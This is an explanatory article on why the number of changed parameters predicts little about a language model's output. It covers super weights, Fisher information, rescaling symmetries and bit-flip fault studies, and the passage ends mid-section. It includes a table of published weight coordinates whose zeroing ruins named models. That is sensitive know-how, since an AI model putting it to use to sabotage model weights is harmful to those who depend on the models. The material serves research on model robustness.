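# How changing very few parameters can damage a whole model

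## The parts of a language model, and three ways to measure an update

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. After training, they stay the same for every input. Current models have billions of them. People who retrain, shrink or edit a model often report how many parameters they changed as a measure of the size of the change, but this number can be very misleading about the effect on the model's output. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing a single weight from Llama-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion parameters, turns its output to gibberish,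 while zeroing 7,000 other outlier weights, some of them larger, does little damage.

### One token's path through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a long stack of similar blocks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for the Llama family, whose design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. One small model, described in *SiameseNorm* (2026), has about 1.3 billion parameters, 16 layers and a vocabulary of 50,280 tokens.

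The model first looks up each input token in the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. In this model, each row has 2,048 numbers and the matrix has about 103 million weights. A copy of the token's row becomes the starting value of its residual stream, the running vector to which every block adds its output. Each of the 2,048 positions in that vector is a coordinate. The residual stream is an activation, meaning that the model computes it afresh for each input, whereas the embedding row is a set of parameters.

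Every layer consists of an attention block and then a feed-forward block, and in Llama each block begins by normalizing its input. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length and multiplies by the square root of the number of coordinates. With two coordinates, (3, 4) becomes about (0.85, 1.13), and so does (30, 40). But (30, 4) becomes about (1.40, 0.19). Its second coordinate is six times smaller than when the input was (3, 4), because all coordinates are divided by the same length. An older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Most models then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, and LayerNorm usually adds a learned bias as well. The first OLMo models, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, have no learned numbers in their normalization layers.

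Attention moves information between tokens. Three matrices turn each normalized vector into a query, a key and a value. For each token, the block computes scores by taking the dot product of the token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token, then scaling the results. A softmax turns these scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The block then averages the values, using the shares as weights. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices, and a final matrix converts their combined results into a vector that the block adds to the stream.

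The feed-forward block works on each token separately. Two matrices each expand the 2,048 coordinates into 8,192 intermediate numbers. The block passes one set through a smooth non-linear function and multiplies the two sets together, entry by entry. The down projection, a matrix of 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, then brings the products back to 2,048 numbers, which go into the stream. The weight in row k and column i of the down projection multiplies intermediate number i and adds the product to coordinate k, at every token. The Llama-7B weight that Yu and colleagues zeroed is in row 3968 and column 7003 of the down projection in layer 2.

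After the last block, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. To write text, the program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

### Why later layers can still read an early write

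Count the blocks with l, and let F stand for whatever block l computes. The update rule of a Llama-style model is

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(norm(h(l)))

where h(l) is the stream as it enters block l. Applying the rule three times gives

h(4) = h(1) + F1(norm(h(1))) + F2(norm(h(2))) + F3(norm(h(3)))

and the pattern continues to the end of the model. No block replaces the stream. If a changed weight makes block 2 add an extra 5 to some coordinate, that 5 is still a term in the sum when block 60 takes its input, unless some block in between has added a −5 to the same coordinate. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel on these grounds: each layer reads from it by a linear projection, writes to it by another, and whatever one layer has written persists until a later layer deletes it. They saw hints that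 some neurons and attention heads do such deleting, since their input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. Their own models had no feed-forward blocks and they left normalization out of the algebra, but the additive rule holds with both.

An early write therefore affects the output by two routes. It stays in the sum unchanged until the final normalization, and it also enters the input of every later block, where it can alter what that block adds. A weight near the end of the model has few blocks after it, so it affects the output mostly by the direct route.

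Adding a write to the stream makes it available to the later layers, but doesn't guarantee a strong effect. Normalization divides by the length of the whole vector, so a write of 5 is a large part of a stream vector of length 10 but a negligible part of one of length 5,000. The effect also depends on the later layers' weights, and a block hardly responds if its matrix has tiny entries at the coordinate that was written to.

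### Where the normalization sits

The update rule above normalizes a copy of the stream before each block, without normalizing the stream itself. This layout is called pre-norm, and *GeoNorm* (2026) describes it as the predominant choice today. The original 2017 transformer and BERT, Google's widely used 2018 text encoder, use post-norm, which adds the block's output to the stream and then normalizes the result.

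h(l+1) = norm(h(l) + F(h(l)))

In a post-norm model, each normalization rescales the whole stream, including everything earlier blocks wrote to it, so the stream is no longer a plain sum. Each learned gain also multiplies the stream itself. In a pre-norm model, changing a gain alters only the input to one block, except for the gain of the final normalization, which applies to the whole stream.

*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains much of pre-norm's appeal by how it behaves in training. Post-norm models need a warm-up, a period in which the training steps start very small and grow. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm model scored around 34 with a warm-up and 8.45 without one on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Xiong and colleagues could train pre-norm models without a warm-up.

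The term "post-norm" is also used for a third layout. OLMo 2 computes h(l) + norm(F(h(l))), normalizing the block's output before adding it to the stream. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists OLMo 2 among the post-norm models but notes in a footnote that its arrangement differs from the original one, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) describes a post-normalization structure that OLMo 3 inherited from OLMo 2. In these models the stream is still a sum, as in pre-norm, but a block can write a huge value into it only if the block's gain is large. Below, post-norm means normalization of the stream itself.

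### Count, distance and effect

Retraining, editing and zeroing all change a model's parameters, and the change can be measured in three ways. The count is how many parameters changed. The distance is how far they moved, usually calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences, called the norm of the update. The functional change is how much the model's output probabilities differ over a stated set of inputs. It depends on which inputs are chosen. For example, an update that alters only the answers to questions about one city produces a large functional change on those questions but almost none on cooking recipes.

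Count and distance measure only the change in the parameters, so both can be large while the model's outputs stay the same. Sun and colleagues leave the gain out of their formulas because the matrix that follows can absorb it. For the same reason, doubling every gain in such a model and halving every entry of the matrices that take in the normalized vectors would change a large part of the model by a considerable distance without changing the outputs, except for rounding.

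Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) report the opposite case in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They zeroed two weights in OLMo-1B, at positions that Yu and colleagues had listed, and the two largest down-projection weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an Alibaba model of similar size. OLMo-1B lost its ability to predict text, while Qwen was unaffected on every test. Both updates changed two weights, but OLMo-1B moved a shorter distance than Qwen. The paper reports that the top weight is 0.83 in OLMo-1B and 1.20 in Qwen, so zeroing both weights moves OLMo-1B by at most about 1.17, while zeroing the larger Qwen weight alone moves Qwen by 1.20.

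The number of changed parameters can also mean either how many numbers are trained or how many weights end up different. A rank-one update to a matrix with m rows and n columns adds the product of a column vector u, with m entries, and a row vector v, with n entries. Training adjusts m + n numbers and alters mn weights, provided no entry of u or v is exactly zero. If u is (1, 2) and v is (3, 1, −1), the update is a matrix with rows (3, 1, −1) and (6, 2, −2), so training five numbers alters six weights. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, training 4,096 numbers alters 4,194,304 weights. The distance equals the length of u times the length of v, so it can take any positive value whatever the two counts are.

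LoRA, the most common method of this family, keeps the original weights frozen and adds several rank-one updates to each matrix. Subramanian and colleagues trained eight per matrix, on the four attention matrices in each of OLMo-1B's 16 layers. That takes 8 × (2,048 + 2,048) = 32,768 numbers for each of the 64 matrices, or about 2.1 million in total, which they report as 0.16% of the model. Adding these updates changes all 64 × 4,194,304 weights in those matrices, about 268 million, or a fifth of the model. Their discussion compares the 2.1 million with "4.2M positions", but the second figure covers only one matrix. Across all 64, the method changes 128 weights for every number it trains, so the 0.16% measures how much the method stores and gives little idea of how much of the model it changes.

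### Perplexity, and what collapse looks like

Functional change compares a model with its earlier version. Most experiments on damaged models report a cruder measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a fixed text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the text's tokens. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, their average is 1.46, and the perplexity is about 4.3, as if the model had been choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens each time. If the last probability drops from 0.1 to 0.0001, perplexity rises to about 43.

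A model that spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary would have a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size. When Subramanian and colleagues set two of OLMo-1B's weights to zero, its perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, rose from 13.09 to 47,951, close to the 50,280 that an even spread would give. Perplexity can go even higher if a model gives the correct tokens less probability than an even spread would. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the measured value went to infinity, presumably because the probabilities became too small for the 16-bit arithmetic.

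Multiple-choice accuracy often falls too, though less reliably. ARC-Easy is a set of science questions with four options each, so chance is about 25%. OLMo-1B fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, but OLMo-7B, whose perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, only fell from 73.3% to 60.5%. This can happen because the model's answer is whichever option has the lowest perplexity, so accuracy depends only on how the options rank. If the damage makes the right option a thousand times less probable and the wrong ones two thousand times less probable, a model that picked the right option before will still pick it. Subramanian and colleagues also attribute the milder fall to the larger model's capacity, but Mistral-7B, which is the same size, fell from 80.3% to 25.6% in the same experiment. It is still unclear why the ranking survived in OLMo-7B but not in Mistral-7B.

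Damage is easiest to see in the text a model generates. Wesel (2025), in *language models are getting harder to kill*, gave Llama-7B the opening "my favorite condiment is" and got a sensible sentence about mustard. With the one weight set to zero, the model produced a short string of punctuation with stray Greek and Chinese characters. Milder damage tends to look different. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that models repeat words or phrases more after many of their weights are pruned, even when further training has restored some of their knowledge. A model can therefore do well on a knowledge test and still write repetitive text. Perplexity can also miss this fault, because it measures how well the model predicts each token from the true text before it, whereas a model writing freely has to continue from its own mistakes.

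Perplexity also depends on how one measures it. For the undamaged OLMo-1B on WikiText-2, Yu and colleagues report 10.12 and Subramanian and colleagues report 13.09. Differences of that size between papers may come from the model version, the numerical precision or the length of the passages, so a small rise is meaningful only between measurements made with the same set-up. And because perplexity is an average, it barely reflects narrow changes. If an update makes one token in 10,000 a thousand times less probable and leaves the rest alone, perplexity rises by about 0.07%, too little to notice, even if that token is the name of a drug or a digit in a dose.

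## Why the number of changed parameters says little about the change in outputs

For a small update, a standard formula gives the change in the model's outputs from the change to each parameter, and the number of changed parameters doesn't appear in it.

### The formula for small updates

Write θ for the list of all parameters and d for the update, a list of the same length with a zero for every parameter left alone. The usual measure of functional change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For one context x it takes each token y in the vocabulary, computes the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one, and averages these logarithms using the old probabilities as weights:

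KL = Σ p(y | x, θ) · log [ p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, θ + d) ]

The KL divergence between the old and updated models' probabilities is averaged over a set of contexts. It is zero when the two models agree on every probability and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. If the old model writes a long text by sampling from its own probabilities, the updated model's perplexity on that text is about e^KL times the old model's. A KL of 0.05 nats raises perplexity by about 5%, and a KL of 2 nats multiplies it by about 7.4.

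The formula comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a constant, a term proportional to d, and a term made of products of two entries of d. *FAdam* (2024) and *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) both go through the steps. The constant is the KL between the model and itself, which is zero. The second term depends on the average gradient of log p, weighted by p. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so the weighting cancels the division and leaves the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. Only the last term remains:

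KL ≈ ½ dᵀ F d

F is the Fisher information, a square matrix with one row and one column for each parameter. Let g(i) be the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to parameter i. The entry F(i,j) is the average of g(i) · g(j) over contexts and over tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities. Written out, the formula is

KL ≈ ½ [F(1,1) d(1)² + F(2,2) d(2)² + …] + F(1,2) d(1) d(2) + F(1,3) d(1) d(3) + …

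The first group contains the diagonal terms, one per parameter, and the rest are the off-diagonal terms, one per pair of parameters. Only changed parameters contribute, and each one's contribution depends on its sensitivity, the square of its change, and how its effect combines with those of the other changed parameters.

Parameters can differ enormously in sensitivity because some shift the final vector, from which the model computes its logits, much further than others. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) gives the Fisher matrix for this vector. This matrix is the covariance of the output matrix's token vectors, weighted by the next-token probabilities. A parameter is therefore sensitive if changing it moves the final vector a long way in a direction that separates likely next tokens.

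### One parameter against a million

In an invented example, one parameter has F = 400 and moves by 0.1, so the formula gives ½ × 400 × 0.01 = 2 nats. In a second update, a million parameters with F = 0.1 each move by 0.001. Each contributes ½ × 0.1 × 0.000001 = 0.00000005 nats, for a total of 0.05 nats if we ignore the off-diagonal terms. The second update changes a million times as many parameters and covers a distance of 1 rather than 0.1, but it has a fortieth of the effect.

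Ignoring the off-diagonal terms is a big assumption. It holds on average if each parameter moves up or down at random, independently of the others, because the products d(i) d(j) are then positive as often as negative. If all million changes push the same log-probabilities in the same direction, the formula gives 50,000 nats, a million times more than the diagonal terms alone. That is far outside the range where the formula is accurate, but it shows how much coordination can matter. Training coordinates its changes because it computes every entry of the update from the same errors, even though Adam, the usual training algorithm, tends to move most weights by similar amounts.

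### Changing every weight in two matrices without changing the output

Off-diagonal terms can also cancel the diagonal ones completely. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, calls the two matrices that expand the coordinates in a feed-forward block the gate projection, which feeds the non-linear function, and the up projection. Row i of the up projection produces one factor of intermediate number i, and column i of the down projection then multiplies that number.

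Multiplying row i of the up projection by a nonzero number c also multiplies intermediate number i by c. Dividing column i of the down projection by c cancels this and leaves the block's output unchanged. All 8,192 rows can be rescaled this way at once, each with a different c. This doesn't work for the gate projection, because its output goes through a non-linear function, and doubling that function's input doesn't double its output.

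In a block with 2,048 coordinates, this changes all 33.6 million weights of the two matrices. Across the 16 blocks of the 1.3-billion-parameter model described above, it changes 537 million weights, about two fifths of the model, and the outputs stay the same except for rounding. The weights can also move a large distance. With c = 2, the up projection moves by its entire norm and the down projection by half of its norm. Setting the up projection to zero would move the model a shorter distance, but the block would then output nothing.

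Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both equal to 1, and its output depends only on their product. Suppose also that F(1,1), F(2,2) and F(1,2) all equal 1. Raising a by 0.01 and lowering b by 0.01 leaves the product almost unchanged. In the formula, the diagonal terms give 0.0001 nats and the off-diagonal term gives −0.0001, so the total is zero. If both weights rise by 0.01 instead, the off-diagonal term becomes 0.0001 and the total is 0.0002 nats, even though this update changes the same number of weights and has the same norm and diagonal terms.

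Rescaling also makes it hard to compare the sensitivities of individual weights. If a weight doubles and its partner halves, the same absolute change to the doubled weight has half its former effect on the logits, so its diagonal entry in F falls to a quarter. However, a 1% change to that weight has the same effect as before. A large F(i,i) therefore means little unless we know how far the weight is likely to move, which for many kinds of change depends on the weight's size.

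Statistics of the weights' sizes aren't enough to determine how much the outputs change either. Ding fitted a two-parameter curve to the magnitudes in each matrix of 12 models from seven families. The shape parameter for feed-forward matrices had medians between 1.186 and 1.204, close to the 1.20 expected from random starting weights. In five Pythia models, whose starting weights are public, this parameter hardly changed even though training had moved and reoriented the matrices considerably. Ding doesn't present either fitted number as a predictor of performance.

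### A few sensitive directions and many flat ones

Since parameters interact, it helps to look at directions in which many parameters move together. An eigenvector of F is a direction whose effect doesn't interact with that of the other eigenvectors. Its eigenvalue λ measures how sensitive the outputs are to movement along it, and moving a distance r gives a KL of about ½ λ r². The list of all eigenvalues is called the spectrum.

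Researchers have mostly measured spectra in networks much smaller than today's language models. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) summarizes findings that most eigenvalues lie close to zero, while a small fraction lie far above the rest. Training gradients also point largely along the few sensitive directions. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) traces the near-zero eigenvalues to changes that resemble the rescaling above but cancel only approximately. It also derives one source of the very large eigenvalues in a two-layer network. The network's non-linear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the intermediate numbers never cancel one another and their effects add up along one dominant direction.

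A spectrum estimated from a sample can look more uneven than the true spectrum. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) used 1,500 images to estimate the Fisher spectrum of a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten image classes. Such an estimate has at most 15,000 nonzero eigenvalues, however many parameters the network has. But the distribution of eigenvalues settled as the number of images grew, so sampling doesn't seem to have caused the unevenness here.

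For large language models, the evidence is more limited. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated a spectrum for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, and describes it as the first for a language model of about that size. The paper used passages of 64 tokens and only ten steps of an iterative method, and calls the result indicative. The spectrum is also that of the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the prediction error on real text, and not that of the Fisher matrix. The two matrices are equal if the model's probabilities match the distribution of the data, as *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) explains. They clearly differed here, because the Hessian had very large negative eigenvalues, which a Fisher matrix cannot have.

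An uneven spectrum implies that random updates should be much safer than the worst update of the same length. The expected KL is ½ r² times the average eigenvalue for a random direction, and ½ r² times the largest eigenvalue for the worst direction. In a hypothetical model with 7 billion parameters, where 1,000 eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the worst direction would produce 7 million times the KL of a random one on average.

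Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested random and deliberately harmful updates on models of seven to eight billion parameters. When they added random noise to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B, its mathematics and general knowledge scores stayed exactly the same up to a norm of about 125. When they instead used optimization to search for the most harmful direction, every score collapsed at the smallest norm they tried. Random noise with a norm of about 500 reduced the model's coding score to zero, but the difference between Qwen2.5-7B and its mathematics variant, which both work well, has a norm of about 1,821. The norm of an update on its own therefore predicts very little about its effect, even among updates that change every parameter.

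### Random errors in single numbers

An eigenvector may combine billions of parameters, so a spectrum can't show whether changing any one of them would damage the model. Hardware errors are a better test. Radiation, voltage fluctuations and ageing chips sometimes flip a bit in a stored or computed number, and several groups have imitated these errors by flipping random bits while a model runs.

How much a bit flip changes a number depends on which bit flips. The common 16-bit format, float16, has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the mantissa, which holds the digits. If a weight is 0.01, flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes it by less than 0.00001, and flipping the sign bit gives −0.01. Flipping bit 14, the highest exponent bit, multiplies the weight by 65,536 and gives about 655. No other single flip can turn a weight between −1 and 1 into a number of magnitude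 2 or more.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected single bit flips into three models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters and scored them on 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 84.00% undamaged and 62.79% with bit 14 of a random activation flipped. Flips at other bit positions gave scores between 80.46% and 92.89%. Some of these are well above the undamaged score, so the measurements have several points of noise. If only bit 14 did harm, a flip at a random bit position would lower the score by an average of one sixteenth of the 21-point drop, or about 1.3 points. The measured loss for such flips was still close to this, at 1.29 points.

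Flipped weights seem to follow the same pattern. Phi's average score over the 13 tasks was 65.5% undamaged, 64.0% with one bit flipped in one weight, and 61.9% with two bits flipped in the same weight. Two random flips are twice as likely as one to include the highest exponent bit, and the drop in score roughly doubled, from 1.6 to 3.6 points. When the model writes long answers, a flipped weight does more lasting harm than a flipped activation, because the model keeps using the wrong weight for every later token.

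Other experiments also found that the damage depends on which bit flips, though they measured damage differently. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the numbers that a graphics processor's instructions use, and counted an error whenever any output token differed from the undamaged run. Flipping bit 30, the highest exponent bit in a 32-bit number, silently changed the output in up to 23.4% of runs for GPT-2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2. The other runs, about three in four, gave the same output or crashed visibly. For low-order bits, the rates of silent change were 26.5 and 95.8 times lower, under 1% in both models. *GoldenTransformer* (2025) flipped only mantissa bits in GPT-2 and found the model fairly robust, with small and variable effects on perplexity.

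The effect of a bit flip during training also depends on which bit flips. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected repeated faults while training a model of 60 million parameters. Only faults in exponent bits had a measurable effect, and faults in six bit positions produced invalid numbers. These were bits 12 to 14 and 28 to 30 of a 32-bit register, where the top three exponent bits would be if the register held two 16-bit numbers.

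The damage also depends on the number format. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best from errors in quantized integers, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, the same number as float32, so a flip in either format can multiply a number by about 10³⁸. A random flip is twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit in bfloat16 because it has half as many bits in total. An 8-bit integer is safer because flipping its top bit moves it by 128 steps out of 256, which keeps it within the range that the matrix's other weights can take.

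Even so, flipping one bit in certain integer weights can ruin a model. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped each bit of the 8-bit weights in OPT-125M, a small Meta model, with a probability of 0.0003. Most of the 500 trials left perplexity near normal, but 26 (5.2%) pushed it above 100, and the worst reached 6,442. Each trial flipped about 200,000 bits if all the matrices in the model's blocks were eligible. But when the experimenters replayed the flips from some of the collapsed trials one at a time, they found single flips that caused the collapse on their own. If one flip caused each of the 26 collapses, about one bit in four million can ruin the model, or fewer than 200 in total. This is a rough estimate for one small model, but it shows how a model can tolerate nearly all random flips and still be ruined by any one of a few.

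An average score can hide severe damage in a few runs. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, ran over 13 million fault injections on models such as Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Falcon3. To simulate memory errors, they flipped two bits of one weight, since the memory of modern graphics processors usually corrects single flips. Performance fell by 2.28% on average over all their settings and by 13.09% in the worst one. A mean loss of 2% could come from a small loss in every run or from complete failure in a few, and the evidence on bit positions suggests the second. They also found that generated text deteriorated more than accuracy scores suggested, and concluded that language models are not truly resilient to random flips.

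The damage depends on where the error occurs as well as on which bit changes. When Huang and colleagues compared parts of the last block on BoolQ, errors in the down projection's output did the most damage in all three models. Phi's score, for example, fell to 76.78%. They attribute this to the down projection reducing many intermediate numbers to fewer coordinates, which concentrates an error. Another possible reason is that the down projection writes straight into the residual stream, with no non-linear function in between to reduce the error.

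Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. In Phi-3.5-MoE, only 20 to 30% of the experts were active on two of the tasks, so many flipped weights were never used. The router holds less than 0.1% of the parameters, but a single error there can send tokens to the wrong experts and severely degrade the model.

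### Where the formula breaks down

The formula describes sensitivity at the starting point, so it can be very inaccurate when a parameter moves far. For example, suppose a model has two possible tokens, A and B, and one weight w equal to the difference between their logits. The Fisher information is then p(1 − p), where p is the probability of A. For a step of 0.1 from w = 0, where p is 0.5, the formula and the exact calculation both give 0.00125 nats.

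If w is 9.21, then p is 0.9999. The Fisher information is only 0.0001, because small changes to w hardly alter the probabilities when p is so close to 1. Setting w to zero is a step of 9.21, for which the formula predicts a KL of 0.004 nats. The exact KL is 0.69 nats, about 160 times more, because the model now splits its probability evenly between A and B. The formula can also overestimate the KL, as when w moves from 0 to 5 and it predicts 3.1 nats instead of the exact 1.8.

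Zeroing an outlier weight is a large step even if the weight's Fisher information is small, because the weight moves by its whole value. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a typical weight is also a large step, because it sends the weight far beyond its normal range. In both cases, the activations that the weight produces change so much that later blocks respond quite differently from how they would to a small change.

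Damage can also set in abruptly. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B solved 88% of coding problems without noise, 86% with noise of norm about 170, and 74% at 335, but none at 500. Under the formula, KL grows with the square of the distance, so it would rise only 2.25-fold from 335 to 500.

Part of the abruptness comes from the scoring, because a coding answer counts as either right or wrong. Chen and colleagues found that likelihood-based measures changed smoothly under the same kind of noise. Suppose an answer needs 200 tokens and any wrong one spoils it. With an error rate of 0.5% per token, 37% of answers succeed, but at 5% only about one in 30,000 does. A modest rise in the per-token error rate can therefore look like a sudden loss of ability. Chen and colleagues argue that a threshold is not the whole explanation, because moderate noise often changed an answer's wording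 but left it correct. The range of harmless noise also grew with model size. Qwen2.5-0.5B had no clear harmless range, and the range for the 32-billion-parameter version was nearly twice that of the 7-billion one.

For large steps, there is no substitute for making the change and running the model, as Yu and colleagues did with Llama-7B.

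## Single weights whose removal ruins a model

Yu and colleagues use the term "super weight" for a single weight that makes a model's text generation collapse when it is set to zero. Searching Llama-7B by zeroing each weight in turn would take seven billion test runs, but they needed only a few because a very influential weight visibly affects the activations.

### Finding a super weight with one prompt

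The search relies on how the down projection does its arithmetic. Write x(i) for a token's intermediate number i, and W(k,i) for the weight in row k and column i. The block then adds

y(k) = W(k,1) x(1) + W(k,2) x(2) + W(k,3) x(3) + …

to coordinate k of the token's stream. In Llama-7B, this sum has about 11,000 products, which are usually small and mostly cancel one another. If a typical weight is 0.01 and a typical intermediate number is 0.1, a typical product is 0.001, and 11,000 of them with random signs add up to about 0.1.

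Suppose, as an invented example, that one intermediate number is 300, the weight that multiplies it is 2, and the other products sum to about 0.1. Then y(k) is about 600, and zeroing this one weight brings it back to about 0.1. In another column, where the intermediate number is 0.1, zeroing a larger weight of 3 changes y(k) by only 0.3. The effect of zeroing a weight therefore depends on the number it multiplies as well as on the size of the weight.

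A product like this shows up as an extreme value on both sides of the down projection. Yu and colleagues ran a single prompt through Llama-7B and recorded the largest number entering and the largest number leaving the down projection in each layer. Both were extreme in layer 2 (the third block, since numbering starts at zero). The position of the extreme input, 7003, gives the weight's column, and the position of the extreme output, 3968, gives its row. (A caption in the paper swaps "row" and "column", but the published coordinates put the row first.) They then zeroed this weight and repeated the search on the altered model until the extreme activations had mostly gone.

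The extreme output is an example of a massive activation. Massive activations are thousands of times larger than typical ones and appear at a few fixed coordinates on a few tokens. Zeroing the super weight reduced this activation by 75%, so the arithmetic in the real model is less simple than in the example above, and other weights must supply the remaining quarter.

A single prompt is little evidence of which weights produce spikes on other texts. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages from WikiText-2 through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Of the 58 weights recorded, nine did so in every passage and four more in at least half. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, and nobody seems to have tested whether removing the rest of the nine damages it. Wesel, who searched mixture-of-experts models with an adapted version of the released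 code, found that some spikes appeared with the code's demonstration prompt but vanished when he averaged over 100 varied prompts. A weight that produces a spike on one prompt is therefore only a candidate, and confirming it still requires zeroing the weight and measuring the damage.

### The damage to Llama-7B

Setting Llama-7B's super weight to zero raised its perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211 on WikiText-2, a factor of about 214, and from 7.08 to 764 on C4, a large collection of web text, a factor of about 108. The paper's abstract gives the increase as three orders of magnitude, which is too high for Llama-7B but fits the later results for OLMo-1B, where perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663.

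Average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Yu and colleagues put the average for guessing at about 30%, so the damaged model did only slightly better than chance. The worst result was on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage without being given options, and its score fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

Zeroing the 7,000 other weights with the largest magnitudes, while keeping the super weight, raised perplexity on WikiText-2 only to 6.08 and lowered average accuracy only to 69.2%. Some of those weights were larger than the super weight. Zeroing the super weight raised the loss by 5.4 nats per token, while zeroing the 7,000 others raised it by 0.07, an average of about 0.00001 per weight.

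The damaged model also gave more probability to stopwords, tokens such as "the" and the comma that occur in almost any text. Over 500 prompts from LAMBADA, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of the full stop rose about fivefold, and that of the comma rose about tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the undamaged model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the" at 9.0%, so the probability was also spread over many tokens.

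Yu and colleagues describe this as the super weight suppressing stopwords, but don't explain how. Another possibility is that the damaged model can no longer make good use of the context and therefore favours words that are common everywhere. The probabilities they report fit both explanations.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether losing the massive activation accounts for the damage. They zeroed the super weight, then restored the original massive activation at the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, recovering about 43% of the loss, but perplexity on WikiText-2 only fell from 1,211 to 721. The super weight multiplies intermediate number 7003 at every token, and the product is extreme at only a few of them, so some of the remaining damage presumably comes from the weight's ordinary contributions at the other tokens.

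The 43% may be too high because the results table seems to contain a copying error. On two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and Winogrande, the partly repaired model has the same scores as the undamaged model to two decimal places (56.93% and 70.01%), while on the other five it scores far lower. Restoring the activation recovers about 31% of the lost accuracy over those five tests.

Increasing the super weight affects the model much less than removing it. Yu and colleagues multiplied it by factors from 0 to 3, and accuracy usually stayed about the same or rose slightly for factors between 1 and 2. At the best factor, Llama-7B's average accuracy rose from 70.12% to 70.51%, and the gains for Llama-13B, Llama-30B and Mistral-7B were 0.1 points or less. These gains may be partly due to chance, because Yu and colleagues chose the factor that scored best on the same tests.

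### Where the known super weights are

Yu and colleagues published the coordinates for nine models. All 21 weights are in down projections.

| Model | Layer | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 2 | 3968 | 7003 |
| Llama-13B | 2 | 2231 | 2278 and 6939 |
| Llama-30B | 3 | 5633 | 12817 and 17439 |
| Llama-30B | 10 | 5633 | 14386 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2533 | 7890 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3 | 4743 | 7678 |
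| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 1 | 2070 | 7310 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 1764 | 1710 and 8041 |
| OLMo-7B | 1 | 269 | 7467 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 269 | 8275 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 | 269 | 453 |
| OLMo-7B | 24 | 269 | 2300 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2 | 525, 1113 and 1693 | 808 |
| Phi-3-mini | 4 | 525, 1113 and 1693 | 2723 |

In each of the four Llama and OLMo models that have several super weights, those weights are all in the same row, so they write to the same coordinate of the residual stream. In OLMo-7B, for example, four weights in four different layers write to coordinate 269. In Phi-3-mini, a single intermediate number in each of two layers instead feeds the same three coordinates.

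Most super weights are in layers 1 to 4. The paper describes them as always being in an early layer, but Llama-30B has one in layer 10 and OLMo-7B has one in layer 24 of 32. Yu and colleagues also found that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-chat, which were trained further to follow instructions, have super weights at the same coordinates as the original models.

### Why zeroing the largest weights can do nothing

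Subramanian and colleagues repeated the zeroing experiment on ten models. For five, they report using coordinates from Yu and colleagues. For the other five, they zeroed the two down-projection weights with the largest magnitudes.

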